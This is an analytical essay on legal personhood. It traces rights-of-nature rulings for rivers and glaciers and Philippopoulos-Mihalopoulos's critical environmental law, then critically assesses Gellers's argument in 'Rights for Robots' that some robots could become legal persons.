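# Andreas Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos's critical environmental law as a basis for robot rights

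## Legal persons and the rights of nature, 1972 to 2017

From 2011 on, the legal theorist Andreas Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos developed "critical environmental law", which puts neither humanity nor nature at the centre and treats human, natural and artificial bodies as continuous. In *Rights for Robots* (2021), the political scientist Joshua Gellers combined this theory with court rulings on the rights of rivers and glaciers, and argued that some machines could be legal persons too. The rulings belong to a movement that began in the United States in 1972, and they depend on a much older legal device, the legal person.

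### Persons without minds

A legal person is any entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties. Being human has not always been enough to qualify, since Roman law did not count slaves as persons. It is also not required. Modern law treats companies as persons that can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and courts have let people sue a ship itself, as if it had done the wrong. Nobody infers from this that a company or a ship has experiences. Lawmakers and judges grant the status because it solves a practical problem, such as who owns a company's warehouse when its shareholders keep changing.

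The Uttarakhand High Court quoted Indian case law on Hindu idols at length in *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), its ruling on the Ganges and Yamuna. In 1969 the Supreme Court of India held that a consecrated idol can own property and owe tax through a *shebait*, a manager whose position resembles that of a child's guardian. The manager acts for the idol, and the law treats those acts as the idol's own. A 1999 ruling added that a simple piece of wood or stone may become such an idol once worshippers consecrate it. On this account, the material hardly matters, and an object becomes a legal person through a "particular bent of mind" in the people around it.

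All these are legal rights, which exist because a legal system recognises and enforces them. A moral right is a claim that people ought to respect whether or not any law backs it. Either kind can exist without the other. A shell company has legal rights that no one would defend on moral grounds, and a Roman slave had moral rights that no Roman court would enforce. So it is fairly easy to show that robots *could* be legal persons, but this leaves open whether anyone morally owes a robot anything.

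### Who counts in environmental ethics

Environmental philosophers have mostly argued about the moral question. Anthropocentrism is the view that human interests come first, so a duty to protect a forest is owed to the people who benefit from it. Biocentrism extends moral worth to every living thing. Its best-known defender, Paul Taylor, argued in the 1980s that each organism has a good of its own, which it strives to achieve, and that humans are not superior to other living things. He thought that only moral agents could hold moral rights, which excluded plants, but that humans still had duties towards everything alive.

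Taylor also briefly considered machines and excluded them because he thought a goal-directed machine gets its goals from a programmer and so has no good of its own. The legal scholar Christopher Stone replied in 1987 that as programs grow more complex, their outputs become harder to trace to anything a programmer intended. In a footnote, Taylor had left open whether to exclude machines that function as human brains do.

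Ecocentrism is the view that whole ecosystems, including their non-living parts, matter morally in themselves. The ecologist Aldo Leopold summarized it as judging conduct by whether it helps preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the living community. Arne Naess, the philosopher who founded the deep ecology movement, used the word "life" loosely enough to include rivers and landscapes. This difference from biocentrism matters for the cases that follow because a river is not an organism, so a strict biocentrist can protect it only for the sake of the fish.

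The terms "Anthropocene" and "posthumanism" also recur in this literature. The Anthropocene is the proposed name for a geological epoch marked by human influence on the Earth. Geologists voted down the formal proposal in 2024, but legal theorists still use the word. Posthumanism is a family of theories that deny that humans are a separate and privileged kind of thing.

### From Stone's trees to Ecuador's constitution

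In 1972 Stone published "Should Trees Have Standing?", which proposed legal rights for natural objects and for the environment as a whole. Standing is the entitlement to bring a case before a court. Stone gave conditions for a thing to hold legal rights, which Gellers lists as four. A public authority must be willing to review actions that threaten the thing. The thing must be able to bring a legal action on its own behalf, the court must consider injury to the thing itself when granting relief, and the relief must benefit the thing.

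If someone pollutes a stream, a downstream landowner can sue under the ordinary rules, and the court bases the damages on the landowner's losses. The landowner keeps the money and may settle for cash while the pollution continues. Under Stone's proposal, a guardian would sue in the stream's name, the court would count the damage to the stream, and the money would pay for cleaning it.

Stone's article was deliberately timed for *Sierra Club v. Morton*, which the Supreme Court of the United States was then considering. In that case, a conservation group opposed a development in California's Mineral King Valley. The law review's staff put the article in an issue that Justice William O. Douglas was due to review. The Sierra Club lost because it had shown only a general interest and no particular injury. Douglas dissented, cited Stone, and wrote that the case should be named after the valley.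 He argued that if ships and corporations could be persons when courts found it convenient, rivers could be too, and people with a meaningful relation to the water could speak for it.

A dissent is not binding, and more than thirty years passed before an American municipality adopted a law along these lines. To stop companies dumping sewage sludge, Tamaqua Borough in Pennsylvania enacted an ordinance in 2006 that treated residents, "natural communities, and ecosystems" as persons whose civil rights could be enforced. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, a public interest law firm, helped the borough and, two years later, helped draft the corresponding provisions of Ecuador's new constitution. Those provisions also drew on *sumak kawsay*, a Kichwa idea of living well that stresses reciprocity between people and nature. The constitution provides that Nature, or Pachamama, "has the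 right to exist, persist, maintain and regenerate its vital cycles", in the translation Cheema gives in *Rivers With Legal Rights of Humans*.

Petersmann (2022), in *Life Beyond the Law*, calls the rights of nature a "critical liberal response" to ecological threats, one that extends to nature the protected status liberal law had reserved for individual human subjects but keeps the model of the rights-bearing subject. Posthumanist writers want to question the model itself, which is a reason to be cautious about treating every river ruling as a step towards posthumanism.

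### Four rulings

The provincial court in Loja was the first to enforce Ecuador's provisions, in a case about a road. Builders widening the route between Vilcabamba and Quinara had no environmental impact assessment, planning permits or plan for their debris, and rock ended up in the Vilcabamba River. The channel narrowed, the current sped up, and erosion and floods followed. Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle sued, arguing that the project violated the river's rights. On 30 March 2011 the court agreed, granted an injunction and held the provincial government liable. The judges relied on the constitution's article on nature and on the idea that injuries to nature are "generational" because they affect people not yet born. They also quoted at length from a speech by Alberto Acosta, a former president of the assembly that wrote the constitution, who held that ecosystems have value apart from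 their usefulness to humans.

The Colombian case began with illegal mining and logging along the Atrato River, in the Chocó region. Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities said that chemicals dumped in the river threatened their water, their food and their children's lives. They filed an *acción de tutela*, a petition to protect fundamental rights, and lower courts turned them away before the Constitutional Court took the case. Its judgment of November 2016 rests on what it called biocultural rights, meaning the rights of ethnic communities to govern and guard their territories under their own laws and customs, given their special relationship with the land. The court supported these rights with international instruments such as the Convention on Biological Diversity. It then compared anthropocentric, biocentric and ecocentric readings of the constitution, chose the ecocentric one, and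 recognised the river as a subject of rights. The river therefore gained its status through the communities who live with it.

In India, a court made rivers legal persons in response to administrative failure. Mohammed Salim's 2014 petition concerned illegal occupation of government land and a legally required Ganges management board that nobody had set up. In December 2016 the Uttarakhand High Court ordered the evictions and the creation of the board, and banned mining in the riverbed. Three months later the occupiers were still there, and a central government official told the judges that neither Uttarakhand nor Uttar Pradesh was cooperating. The judges called this "a sign of non-governance". On 20 March 2017 they declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries to be legal persons, with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person, and named three officials as their guardians.

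The court reasoned that Hindus hold the rivers sacred, that the rivers sustain a large part of India's population, and that both rivers were in danger of ceasing to exist. It added that the law creates persons as society needs them. Much of the later argument about robots depends on the court's remark that a juristic person "may be any entity, living inanimate, objects or things".

In context, the remark is weaker than it looks in isolation, because the judges went on to tie recognition to "the needs and faith of the society". They described what courts may do but gave no reason to do it for any particular object. The remark is also better founded than it looks, because it comes almost word for word from a 2000 ruling of the Supreme Court of India. As Jolly and Menon (2021) note in *Of Ebbs and Flows*, that ruling gave legal personality to the Guru Granth Sahib, the holy book of the Sikhs.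 India's highest court had thus treated a manufactured object as a legal person seventeen years before the rivers were recognised.

Ten days later, on 30 March 2017, the same two judges extended their ruling to the Gangotri and Yamunotri glaciers and, according to Pursuit's *Will giving the Himalayas the same rights as people protect their future*, to lakes, air, meadows, forests, wetlands, springs and waterfalls. Lalit Miglani, an advocate who had earlier complained about pollution of the Ganges, had asked them to give the Himalayas, glaciers, streams and other water bodies the same status as the two rivers. The judges drew on warnings about climate change and on New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014, which had made a former national park a legal entity. They declared that bodies of water have an intrinsic right not to be polluted. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of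 such cases, they also held that the rights of these entities "shall be equivalent to the rights of human beings".

### What became of the Indian rulings

On 7 July 2017, the Supreme Court of India suspended the first Indian ruling while an appeal was pending. Gellers writes that the Court overturned the ruling, but in *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. v. Mohd. Salim & Ors* (2017) it only told the parties to respond to the appeal and stayed the operation of the High Court's judgment "in the meantime". The order gives no reasons and does not decide whether the judgment was right.

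Krishna (2017), in *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities*, was already complaining that the press had misled readers into thinking the Supreme Court had declared the rivers not to be living entities. Uttarakhand's state government raised practical objections that later accounts sometimes misattribute to the judges. As the legal news site Bar and Bench reported at the time, the state asked who would compensate the victims when the rivers flooded, and pointed out that both rivers run through other states. The question about compensation is a good one, since the High Court had given the rivers liabilities as well as rights.

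Jolly and Menon found the appeals still pending on the Supreme Court's list for 16 December 2019, grouped with the appeal in the Glaciers case, which in effect suspended both rulings. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided either case since. Jolly and Menon welcome the change in outlook but think the High Court granted vague rights without enough attention to their legal consequences.

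Indian High Courts still extended legal personhood to the whole animal kingdom and to Sukhna, a lake in Chandigarh, in rulings from 2018 to 2020, according to *Tamil Nadu's Tamirabharani or Porunai river is now a legal person*, a Down To Earth column by the law teacher Manjeri Subin Sunder Raj. The column also reports that the Supreme Court refused such an extension in 2023. The only attempt to put personhood for nature into an Indian statute was a private member's bill of 2024. It failed, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Will Granting Personhood to the Aravallis in India Help the Fight*.

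On 23 July 2026, the Madras High Court recognised the Tamirabarani River as a person because Hindus worship it as a deity. Subramaniam and Singhal, in *A river became a deity and a person between two hearings*, stress that the grant is narrow, since the court conferred personality only for the river's right not to be polluted. The judges had returned to the part of the doctrine that concerns idols, which the 2017 stay had not affected.

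### Robots before 2020

The debate about robot rights developed separately, mostly among philosophers. It reached the newspapers in 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built in Hong Kong. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the gesture "obviously bullshit".

Most people who ask whether a robot could have rights begin with what philosophers call the properties approach. They pick the feature that they think confers moral status, such as sentience or consciousness, and check whether the robot has it. People usually debate the moral status of animals this way, and some environmental ethicists use the same approach. In 1999, for example, the philosopher Jon Wetlesen proposed that moral status should rise by degrees with the presence of such properties. The approach is hard to apply to machines because philosophers disagree about which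 property matters and there is no agreed test for detecting it in them.

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, both philosophers of technology, responded with a relational approach. They argue that a thing's moral status emerges from how people live with it, talk about it and respond to it, and that judgement about its inner nature tends to come afterwards. This avoids the problem of testing for consciousness. Its weakness is that status seems to follow affection, so a well-loved toy might outrank a stranger nobody cares about. Neither philosopher was writing about Indian law, but the idol cases look much like courts already using a relational approach, based on the relationship between worshippers and the idol.

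Bryson rejected the whole project on different grounds. People design and own robots and decide what goes into them, so they can choose not to build machines that have claims on anyone, and Bryson thinks they should. Bryson holds that artefacts are "discontinuous from nature". If that is right, a ruling about a river is no precedent for a robot.

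## Critical environmental law, 2011 to 2017

Critical environmental law removes lines like the one Bryson draws between artefacts and nature, although Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos was writing for environmental lawyers, not roboticists. He was already asking in *In-enviroment of law* (2008) how to get away from the "hackneyed" choice between putting humans at the centre and putting nature there. He developed his answer over the following decade.

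### An environment nobody can fully know

Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos (2011), in *Law and Ecology*, starts from the paradox that environmental law includes everything and does not exist. Property, planning, criminal and commercial law already deal with pollution, so hardly any of the law on it belongs to environmental lawyers alone. But housing, trade, health and new technology affect the environment, so environmental lawyers can also claim nearly everything. He does not try to resolve this. He attributes part of the problem to the word "environment", which comes from the French *virer*, to turn, and suggests surroundings that turn around something fixed. Lawyers have usually put a human being at that fixed point, one who is strangely pure, with no animal or technological parts.

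He would replace this figure with "hybrid connections" between people, nature and technology. A farmer who irrigates genetically modified maize from a reservoir is part of such a connection, and it is hard to say where the natural part ends. The idea owes much to Donna Haraway, who wrote about cyborgs and laboratory mice, and to Bruno Latour, who described networks of people and things.

Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos's other starting point is ignorance. When regulators set a limit for a chemical in drinking water, they rely on data that scientists will revise, and the accepted way of interpreting the data may change too. In most branches of law, this ignorance would look like a failure, because people rely on the law to tell them what they may do next year. He treats it as a permanent feature of environmental law, because the subject matter is too complex for anyone to know fully.

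To explain how law can work under such conditions, he turned to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, politics and the economy as self-producing, or autopoietic, systems. Biologists first used the term for living things. A legal system consists of legal operations, such as judgments and contracts, that each build on earlier ones. People are outside the system, and so are dead fish until a lawyer presents them as evidence or as a breach of a permit. He compares this to a fever, in which a virus from outside shows up only as the body's own symptom.

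Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos draws four positions from Luhmann. The first is that no system is at the centre, which is what "acentric" means. When a company wants to open a nuclear power plant, lawyers look at planning rules, economists at regional effects and politicians at local opposition, and none of their views overrides the others. The other three are that the human individual is not the basic unit of society, that difference comes before unity (so he distrusts talk of nature's harmony), and that theorists should describe before they prescribe. He admits that this is his own reading of Luhmann and calls it "critical autopoiesis".

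His other main source is Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher who wrote several books with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos takes from them the "plane of immanence", a single surface that holds everything there is, with nothing above it to rank things or give them a purpose. He places environmental law in an "open ecology", a field in which natural, human, artificial, legal and economic processes combine. For example, heavy rain, paved-over fields and planning permission for houses upstream can all help cause a flood.

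### The middle and vulnerability

By 2011, in *The sound of a breaking string*, Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos was contrasting the centre with "the middle". In *Actors or Spectators?* (2013), he turns the contrast into an argument against both anthropocentrism and ecocentrism. He argues that the two sides disagree about what belongs at the centre but agree that something must. He suspects the reason is fear. A centre looks exposed but is really the safest place to be, because a periphery always surrounds it.

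An ecocentrist could fairly reply that "centre" is only a metaphor. Leopold's test at least gives an answer when farmers and fish need the same water, and rejecting the idea of a centre does not by itself provide another test.

Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos compares beginning in the middle to stepping out of a door into a crowd that carries you off. Deleuze and Guattari illustrated the same idea with grass, which has no trunk or single root and can spread in any direction. Nobody in the middle, including lawyers, has an overview.

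Everything in this position is vulnerable, meaning exposed to the world. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos borrows Martin Heidegger's idea that people find themselves thrown into the world, and extends it to apples, animals, tools and "machines, cyborgs, ecosystems", among other things. A thing is vulnerable as soon as it is present, even if it is not conscious, in the way that a bridge is exposed to a flood.

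Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos is not quite consistent about what counts as vulnerable. At one point he writes that vulnerability takes "a mere instinct of risk of potential harm", which a bridge does not have. The broader claim that everything is vulnerable fits the rest of his argument better, but it means lawyers cannot use vulnerability to decide what to protect.

For Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos, every human, plant, "pollution particle or artificial limb" is a singularity, his word for a thing that differs from every other thing, including others of its kind. He distinguishes humans mainly by their power, the extent to which they can affect other bodies, and ties their responsibility to how they use it.

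His two sources still conflict, since Luhmann's systems have boundaries and Deleuze's surface has none. He tries to reconcile them by arguing that a system's boundary does not exist from inside the system, so the system might as well be infinite. The argument is ingenious, but a court's boundary still affects people whose evidence it refuses to hear.

The article closes with four positions:

- Critical environmental law begins in the middle. Lawyers give up the illusion of controlling nature and accept that law is itself a material thing, at work in sick bodies and polluted air.
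- It moves along its open ecology, without fixed lines between the natural, the human and the artificial. He also wants to loosen its dependence on the concept of harm.
- It is singular, so lawyers should treat each problem as new, even if this means taking existing structures apart every time.
- It is immanent. There is no higher ground from which to judge, and reform has to start from the law there is.

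Deleuze and Guattari compare state law to chess, in which players arrange a closed space, and *nomos*, an older kind of law without enclosures, to Go, in which a stone can appear at any point. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos is drawn to *nomos* but doubts that environmental lawyers can stop working within state law.

### Bodies on a tilted surface

In 2017 he published two chapters with nearly the same title. Gellers cites "Critical Environmental Law in the Anthropocene", from a volume that Louis Kotzé edited for the publisher Hart. The other is "Critical Environmental Law as Method in the Anthropocene", from an Elgar handbook of research methods. It addresses how anyone can tell one thing from another if everything is connected, a problem the earlier texts had left unresolved.

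In the Elgar chapter, Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos treats every body as an assemblage, a temporary grouping of human and nonhuman parts. He uses "body" for ideas and institutions as well as people. One of his examples is the "multispecies family", which includes people, animals, conservation agencies, wildlife experts, hobbyists and the law. Such bodies have no firm outlines, which Deleuze illustrated with a forest, since nobody can say exactly where it stops.

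Together these bodies form a continuum, and "ruptures" are the breaks that let one of them stand out from the rest. A rupture may be a real conflict, an unjust exclusion, or a researcher's decision to study one lake and not another. He thinks many ruptures are arbitrary, but that nobody can do without them. A lawyer who treats a wetland as a separate thing should remember that this separation is a rupture the lawyer has made.

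Much of this comes from new materialism, the view that all matter, living or not, has some capacity to act. But Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos thinks some new materialists make the world too flat. His continuum tilts under the stronger bodies, and the tilt affects all the others. Global warming outweighs everybody, a tsunami outweighs the tourists in its way, and a company can often outweigh a single person.

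The tilt helps to explain why, after years of arguing against a sharp line between humans and nonhumans, Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos writes in the chapter that it is important to retain difference "and even perhaps human priority". If humans were just one kind of body among many, it would be hard to hold them specially responsible for warming the planet. He follows the geographer Kathryn Yusoff, who would rather negotiate human exceptionalism than abolish it. He also assigns some humans a much larger share of the blame than others. The human priority he has in mind seems to be one of duty, though someone could quote the same words to limit the claims of nonhumans.

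He ends with four methodological demands. Environmental law should be "ontologised", meaning that lawyers start from the connections that exist and treat the split between human and nonhuman as a habit of thought. It should be material, dealing with bodies and places as well as texts. It should be "mineralised", meaning that lawyers think in geological time and consider legal agency for mineral formations, such as fossil fuels, and even for the planet. And it should be situated, so that responsibility depends on where a body stands in the assemblage, "regardless of proof of causal link".

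### A polluted river

Suppose metals from a mine are building up behind a hydroelectric dam. The operator opens the gates according to readings from sensors in the reservoir. Fish are dying downstream, and farmers, anglers and a town all use the water. Under ordinary rules, a lawyer looks for a claimant who has suffered a loss and a defendant who caused it. The river could be the claimant under Stone's proposal.

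A lawyer who followed critical environmental law would first doubt that the river is the right unit. An arrangement of metals, gates, sensor settings, electricity prices and a discharge permit is killing the fish, and the permit is as much a part of it as the dam. Singling out the river as the victim would be a rupture, perhaps a useful one, but the lawyer would have to justify it. The lawyer would then look at the tilt. The operator can change the flow in minutes, and the anglers cannot. Because responsibility depends on position, the mine and the operator might both be liable even if nobody could prove whose act killed which fish. The remedy might be a new sensor threshold rather than a payment. Since metals can stay in sediment for a very long time, the lawyer would have to plan far beyond the life of the dam.

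The theory leaves most of the hard questions open, including whether the dam should come down, how much water the farmers should give up, and how a court should divide liability between the mine and the operator. The town has a share too, because it uses the electricity, but the theory does not determine how large that share is. It also has no rule for ranking the sensors and the fish, which are both bodies in the assemblage and vulnerable in his sense. Almost anyone would save the fish first because fish are alive and may suffer, but that reason comes from outside the theory.

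### Distance from legal practice

Jones, in *Posthuman international law and the rights of nature*, notes that nobody has yet applied posthuman legal theories in practice, whereas the rights of nature have been applied in domestic law. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos had conceded much of this in 2013, when he wrote that his kind of theory is no "blueprint for action" and that "environmental law cannot save the planet". He argued in defence that a run of emergencies had reduced the field to patching things up, with poor results, and that somebody needed to step back. In 2017 he granted that his notions might seem too large for the daily business of pollution law, but replied that the daily business would have to change. This is a decent argument for ambitious theory, but it does not help a judge decide cases.

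A bigger problem is that if judges rebuild the law for each dispute, the dam's operator cannot know in advance what it has to do. According to Luhmann, the main function of law is to fix such expectations. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos answers that lawyers should also rely on existing legal structures. By 2017 he was calling it a "schizophrenic position" for a researcher to try to preserve old structures while opening new ones.

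His view of prescription also seems to have shifted. In 2011 he warned against it, but the 2017 chapter recommends strict liability for historical damage and puts prevention ahead of economic interests. Both are recognisable legal proposals that someone could support without accepting the plane of immanence.

### Rights, trees and cyborgs

Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos has doubts about environmental human rights because he thinks they keep the human at the centre while trying to add an environmental conscience. A human right to clean water, for instance, protects a river only as far as people need the water. He also argues that property, seen in geological time, is a "planetary loan", less exclusive than owners suppose and closer to a commons.

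Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos does not simply side with Stone either. In the 2013 article, he sets aside the question of whether trees should have standing and asks instead about a law beyond property, in which "the singularity of the tree is equivalent to the singularity of the cyborg". Equivalent here means equally unlike everything else. The same is true of a pollution particle, so this equivalence gives none of them a right. He adds that the law should decide how to treat each one based on the problem at hand, without relying on fixed rules about standing, harm and interest.

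His suggestion about minerals and the planet comes closest to legal personhood, although he speaks of agency, not persons. In the same passage he sorts agents into the human, the nonhuman (animals and plants) and the inhuman (minerals), with no separate category for machines. A robot would presumably count as inhuman, because of its metal and silicon, or as part of a human assemblage.

The University of Westminster's list of Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos's publications, which runs to 2024, contains no title about robots, AI or the rights of nature. His later work turned to water. Tedeschi (2025), in *Book review Hydrojustice*, describes his book *Hydrojustice* as a work of "elemental justice", removed from theories of distributive, procedural and restorative justice. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos included machines in a list of vulnerable things, but it was Gellers who extended this to rights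 for machines.

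## Gellers's argument from rivers to robots, 2021

*Rights for Robots* is about when some robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights. Gellers sets out the environmental part of his case in chapter 4. In chapter 5 he proposes a way to judge which machines might qualify and applies it to a robot dog.

### From the built environment to legal persons

Gellers does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

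1. Humans have changed the planet so much that a purely natural environment no longer exists. The philosopher Steven Vogel, whom Gellers follows here, concludes that people always live in a built environment.
2. No firm line therefore separates natural things from artefacts. Bryson was wrong to call artefacts discontinuous from nature, and the environment includes built things as well as forests.
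3. The legal person is a construct, and lawyers modelled it on a narrow sort of human. The legal scholar Anna Grear describes the model as white, property-owning, acquisitive, male and broadly European. Lawyers can change it.
4. Since all matter can act, as new materialists hold, judges cannot reject a thing just because it is inorganic, or because it lacks a kind of agency that only humans have.
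5. Legal personhood can therefore extend to things that are nonhuman, non-living, inorganic or artificial.
6. Courts have already recognised rivers and glaciers as persons, and the Uttarakhand High Court added that any entity could become one if society needed it.
7. A court or legislature could therefore make a robot a legal person, provided that society has a need for it.

The conclusion is only that a robot *could* be a legal person, which was already plausible because companies and idols are legal persons. Critical environmental law adds a reply to anyone who would accept a river as a legal person but refuse a robot because somebody manufactured it.

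I doubt that the reply works as it stands. Humans may have altered every river on Earth, but that does not make a river the same kind of thing as a robot, any more than dusk makes day the same as night. Gellers mentions a milder view, from the philosopher Keekok Lee, that things are artificial to different degrees, depending on their materials and on how much human effort went into them. Lee's view fits equally well with the fact that humans have changed the planet, and it would make most robots much more artificial than most rivers. New materialism has a similar drawback. If all matter can act, then being inorganic counts against neither robots nor gravel.

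Gellers also uses ecocentrism to suggest that robots might have rights. Naess thought that all living beings have a right to live, and that when their interests conflict, people should consider how vital each interest is and how near the being is to them, including how near it feels. Gellers suggests that a machine might qualify for this right if it matters to a culture, could stop working when threatened, and is lifelike enough for people to care about it. He admits that this takes "some creative interpretation", and it takes a lot, because he uses nearness to decide who has the right, while Naess used it to settle conflicts between beings that already had it.

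### How Gellers codes the four rulings

For each ruling, Gellers recorded what prompted the complaint, what sources the judges used, which ethical approach they took, how far their reasoning matched critical environmental law, and what kinds of things they would treat as legal subjects. He coded all four as ecocentric and found some critical environmental law in each. In Ecuador and Colombia, the judges moved humans away from the centre and gave rights to ecosystems instead of individuals. In India, they widened the definition of a legal person. None of the four rulings redefined nature to include artefacts, so they do not support his claim that the environment includes them.

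The coding is generous. Only the Colombian court compared the ethical approaches and chose ecocentrism outright. Gellers himself says the Indian judges' ecocentrism was moderated by their concern for religious values, the benefits people get from rivers, and future generations. He also notes that all four complaints arose from alleged harm to humans. Another reader could code the Ganges ruling as anthropocentric on the same evidence.

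The judges relied on constitutions, treaties, earlier cases and religious or Indigenous beliefs, and none cited critical environmental law. Gellers writes that each case nevertheless "spoke the language of critical environmental law", though to different degrees. But this kind of coding can only show that the cases resemble the theory, since a judge who believes a river is a goddess can express ideas somewhat like Deleuze's without having read him.

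Gellers's sample is also a problem, because he chose "a few celebrated cases", all of which affirmed rights. He warns that four cases are too few to generalise from and calls his assessment tentative. More cases of the same kind would not have helped much, because it is hard to tell why judges recognise rights without also looking at cases where they refused. He discusses refusals elsewhere in the book and attributes them to rigid legal definitions, hostility to foreign ideas, and judges who got caught up in moral criteria they did not need. One example is still enough to show that a court *can* recognise a nonhuman person.

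### Why India matters most

Gellers reads the Latin American rulings as covering only natural things. The Indian rulings, he writes, "unequivocally support" treating artefacts such as intelligent machines as legal persons if society needs it, because the High Court tied personhood to social need and did not restrict it to any kind of thing. On that reasoning, a robot would not have to count as part of nature. Gellers concedes that extending the idea of nature to the built environment might therefore be "unnecessary as a practical matter".

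This is a bigger concession than Gellers suggests. Critical environmental law was meant to extend the argument for rights from rivers to robots by removing the distinction between them. If the Indian doctrine of social need applies to any kind of entity, a lawyer can argue for robot rights without removing that distinction.

"Unequivocally" is also too strong. The judges were ruling on rivers and glaciers, so their remark about "objects or things" went further than either case required, and the Supreme Court had suspended the Ganges ruling by the time Gellers wrote. In chapter 5 he makes a stronger claim, that the Indian cases recognised "non-living artefactual entities" as legal persons. That is true of the idols in the older case law, but the 2017 judges declared only natural things to be persons.

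Much therefore depends on what counts as a need. Gellers acknowledges weaknesses in this test. Courts tend to notice a need only after the damage has begun, and unelected judges who reshape legal categories may make the law unstable and draw complaints that they are overriding the public. He also says it remains to be seen whether judges would do for machines, whose case is less urgent, what they did for rivers in danger of disappearing.

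### The critical environmental ethic

Gellers first reviews the common tests for moral or legal status and concludes that no single one is sufficient. Consciousness is difficult to verify in anyone else, and Yoshikazu Kanamiya, a roboticist he interviewed, told him that the field lacks an appropriate model of it. Intelligence has no agreed definition. Relational tests are somewhat better, but people differ widely in how readily they see human qualities in objects, and ideas of kinship vary between cultures. Gellers then proposes an ethic and a framework to use together.

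The critical environmental ethic has six elements:

- It is holistic, and does not treat natural and artificial things as different in kind.
- It is "ecocentric-anthropic", meaning that it is concerned with the whole environment but gives humans a special duty to protect it. Gellers takes this partly from deep ecology and partly from a Colombian judge who ordered the release of a captive bear called Chucho.
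- It covers everything that is vulnerable in the open ecology, including assemblages.
- It puts Indigenous and other non-Western worldviews on an equal footing with Western ones. Some of them extend kinship to objects.
- It requires attention to ecology, lived experience, inequality and power.
- It is open to rights for nonhumans, although Gellers thinks that rights have a contradictory status.

Gellers then rewrites Leopold's test so that conduct is right when it tends to bring "inclusion, compassion, and resilience" to everything in the open ecology, and wrong otherwise. These aims can conflict. A sea wall may make a town more resilient but destroy a salt marsh, and the test does not determine which matters more.

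### The multi-spectral framework

Gellers distinguishes four kinds of personhood. Psychological personhood concerns having a mind, and moral personhood concerns acting responsibly. Legal personhood is the status described in earlier sections, and relational personhood comes from an entity's relationships with others. He links them to six factors: mentality, autonomy, capacity, utility, contextuality and physicality. The importance of each factor depends on the situation, and an entity doesn't have to reach a minimum level of any of them. The framework is "multi-spectral" in this sense, unlike a test such as sentience, which an animal either passes or fails.

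An entity's properties still count, but only as they appear to the people or things that deal with it, an idea Gellers takes from Coeckelbergh. If a robot seems to its owner to be in pain, that appearance is relevant even if the robot feels nothing. Observers can weigh each property differently, so two people could apply the framework carefully to the same robot and reach opposite conclusions. Gellers does not regard this as a defect, and calls the ethic and the framework "menus, not quadratic equations".

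### Fi-Do

Gellers describes an elderly woman who lives alone and buys a robot dog, which she calls Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She has lost much of her sight to cataracts but hears well. She talks to Fi-Do all day, and it barks back or cosies up to her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar steals her valuables and Fi-Do's expensive charging station, so she cannot recharge the robot and it goes dead. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and, if so, whether the burglar violated them.

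| Factor | What it covers | Linked to | What the example supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentality | Consciousness, intentionality, sentience | Psychological personhood | Fi-Do yelps when it bumps into a wall |
| Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility, will | Moral personhood | Nothing specific |
| Capacity | Ability to hold rights, burdens and entitlements | Legal personhood | Nothing specific |
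| Utility | Practical reasons for granting personhood | Legal personhood | Might deter burglars and encourage kindness to robots and animals |
| Contextuality | Place in social life and in the ecosystem | Relational personhood | A name, the owner's affection, a place in the household, dependence on a charger |
| Physicality | Materials and appearance | Relational personhood | Very little, since the owner can hardly see it |

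The moral case rests mainly on contextuality. For Gellers, moral personhood starts from the relationship between the owner and the robot. The robot's name and the owner's affection suggest that she already treats Fi-Do as someone, and her society may also attach spiritual value to dogs or to technology. The yelp adds a little to the case because she can hear it. The only concrete legal reason is utility. If letting Fi-Do file a claim would deter burglars from robbing elderly people of their companions, a court could take that into account.

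Two considerations come from critical environmental law and fall under contextuality. They are the robot's vulnerability, since it depends on others to charge it, and its position as the companion of a visually impaired woman. The interest in how people respond to the robot comes more from Coeckelbergh, the idea of felt nearness from Naess, and utility from the case law on companies, ships and rivers.

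Fi-Do's case for personhood seems to depend on affection and usefulness rather than on vulnerability. Suppose that somebody steals the charger of an identical robot sitting unsold in a warehouse. That robot depends on electricity as much as Fi-Do does, but nobody has named it or would miss it, and its case looks much weaker. Now suppose that Fi-Do runs for ten years without charging, and the burglar smashes it instead. It depends less on others, but the owner's affection and the reasons for deterring burglars are the same, so its case is about as good as before.

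Gellers never says whether the burglar violated Fi-Do's rights. He ends by leaving it to legislators or judges to specify any rights the robot might have. Personhood also seems to add little here, because the woman owns the charging station and can already report the theft or sue. A legislature that wanted to protect elderly people's companions could raise the penalty for stealing from them. Personhood would matter more if the owner's interests and the robot's conflicted, for instance if her heirs wanted to scrap Fi-Do.

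His other example comes closer to this. Pat is a humanoid sex robot whose owner feels love for it and takes it out in public. One day on the subway, the owner hits Pat in the face out of self-pity, and some horrified passengers mistake it for a human. Property law would not normally stop people from damaging their own things. Gellers calls the blow "unequivocally unjust" and suggests that legal personhood for Pat could strengthen social norms against domestic violence. But this would again benefit humans. His reasoning resembles the old argument that people who are cruel to animals will become cruel to each other, which is a reason to forbid the cruelty whether or not the victim is a person.

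### Comparing Gellers with Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos

Gellers calls his ethic ecocentric-anthropic, but Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos rejects every centre, including an ecological one. He distinguishes his proposal from ecocentrism in a footnote to his 2017 chapter, writing that "here there is no centre yet there is difference". Gellers's coding of the rulings therefore looks odd, because it treats ecocentrism and critical environmental law as aligned. By the standards of critical environmental law, an ecocentric judgment only moves the centre from humans to nature.

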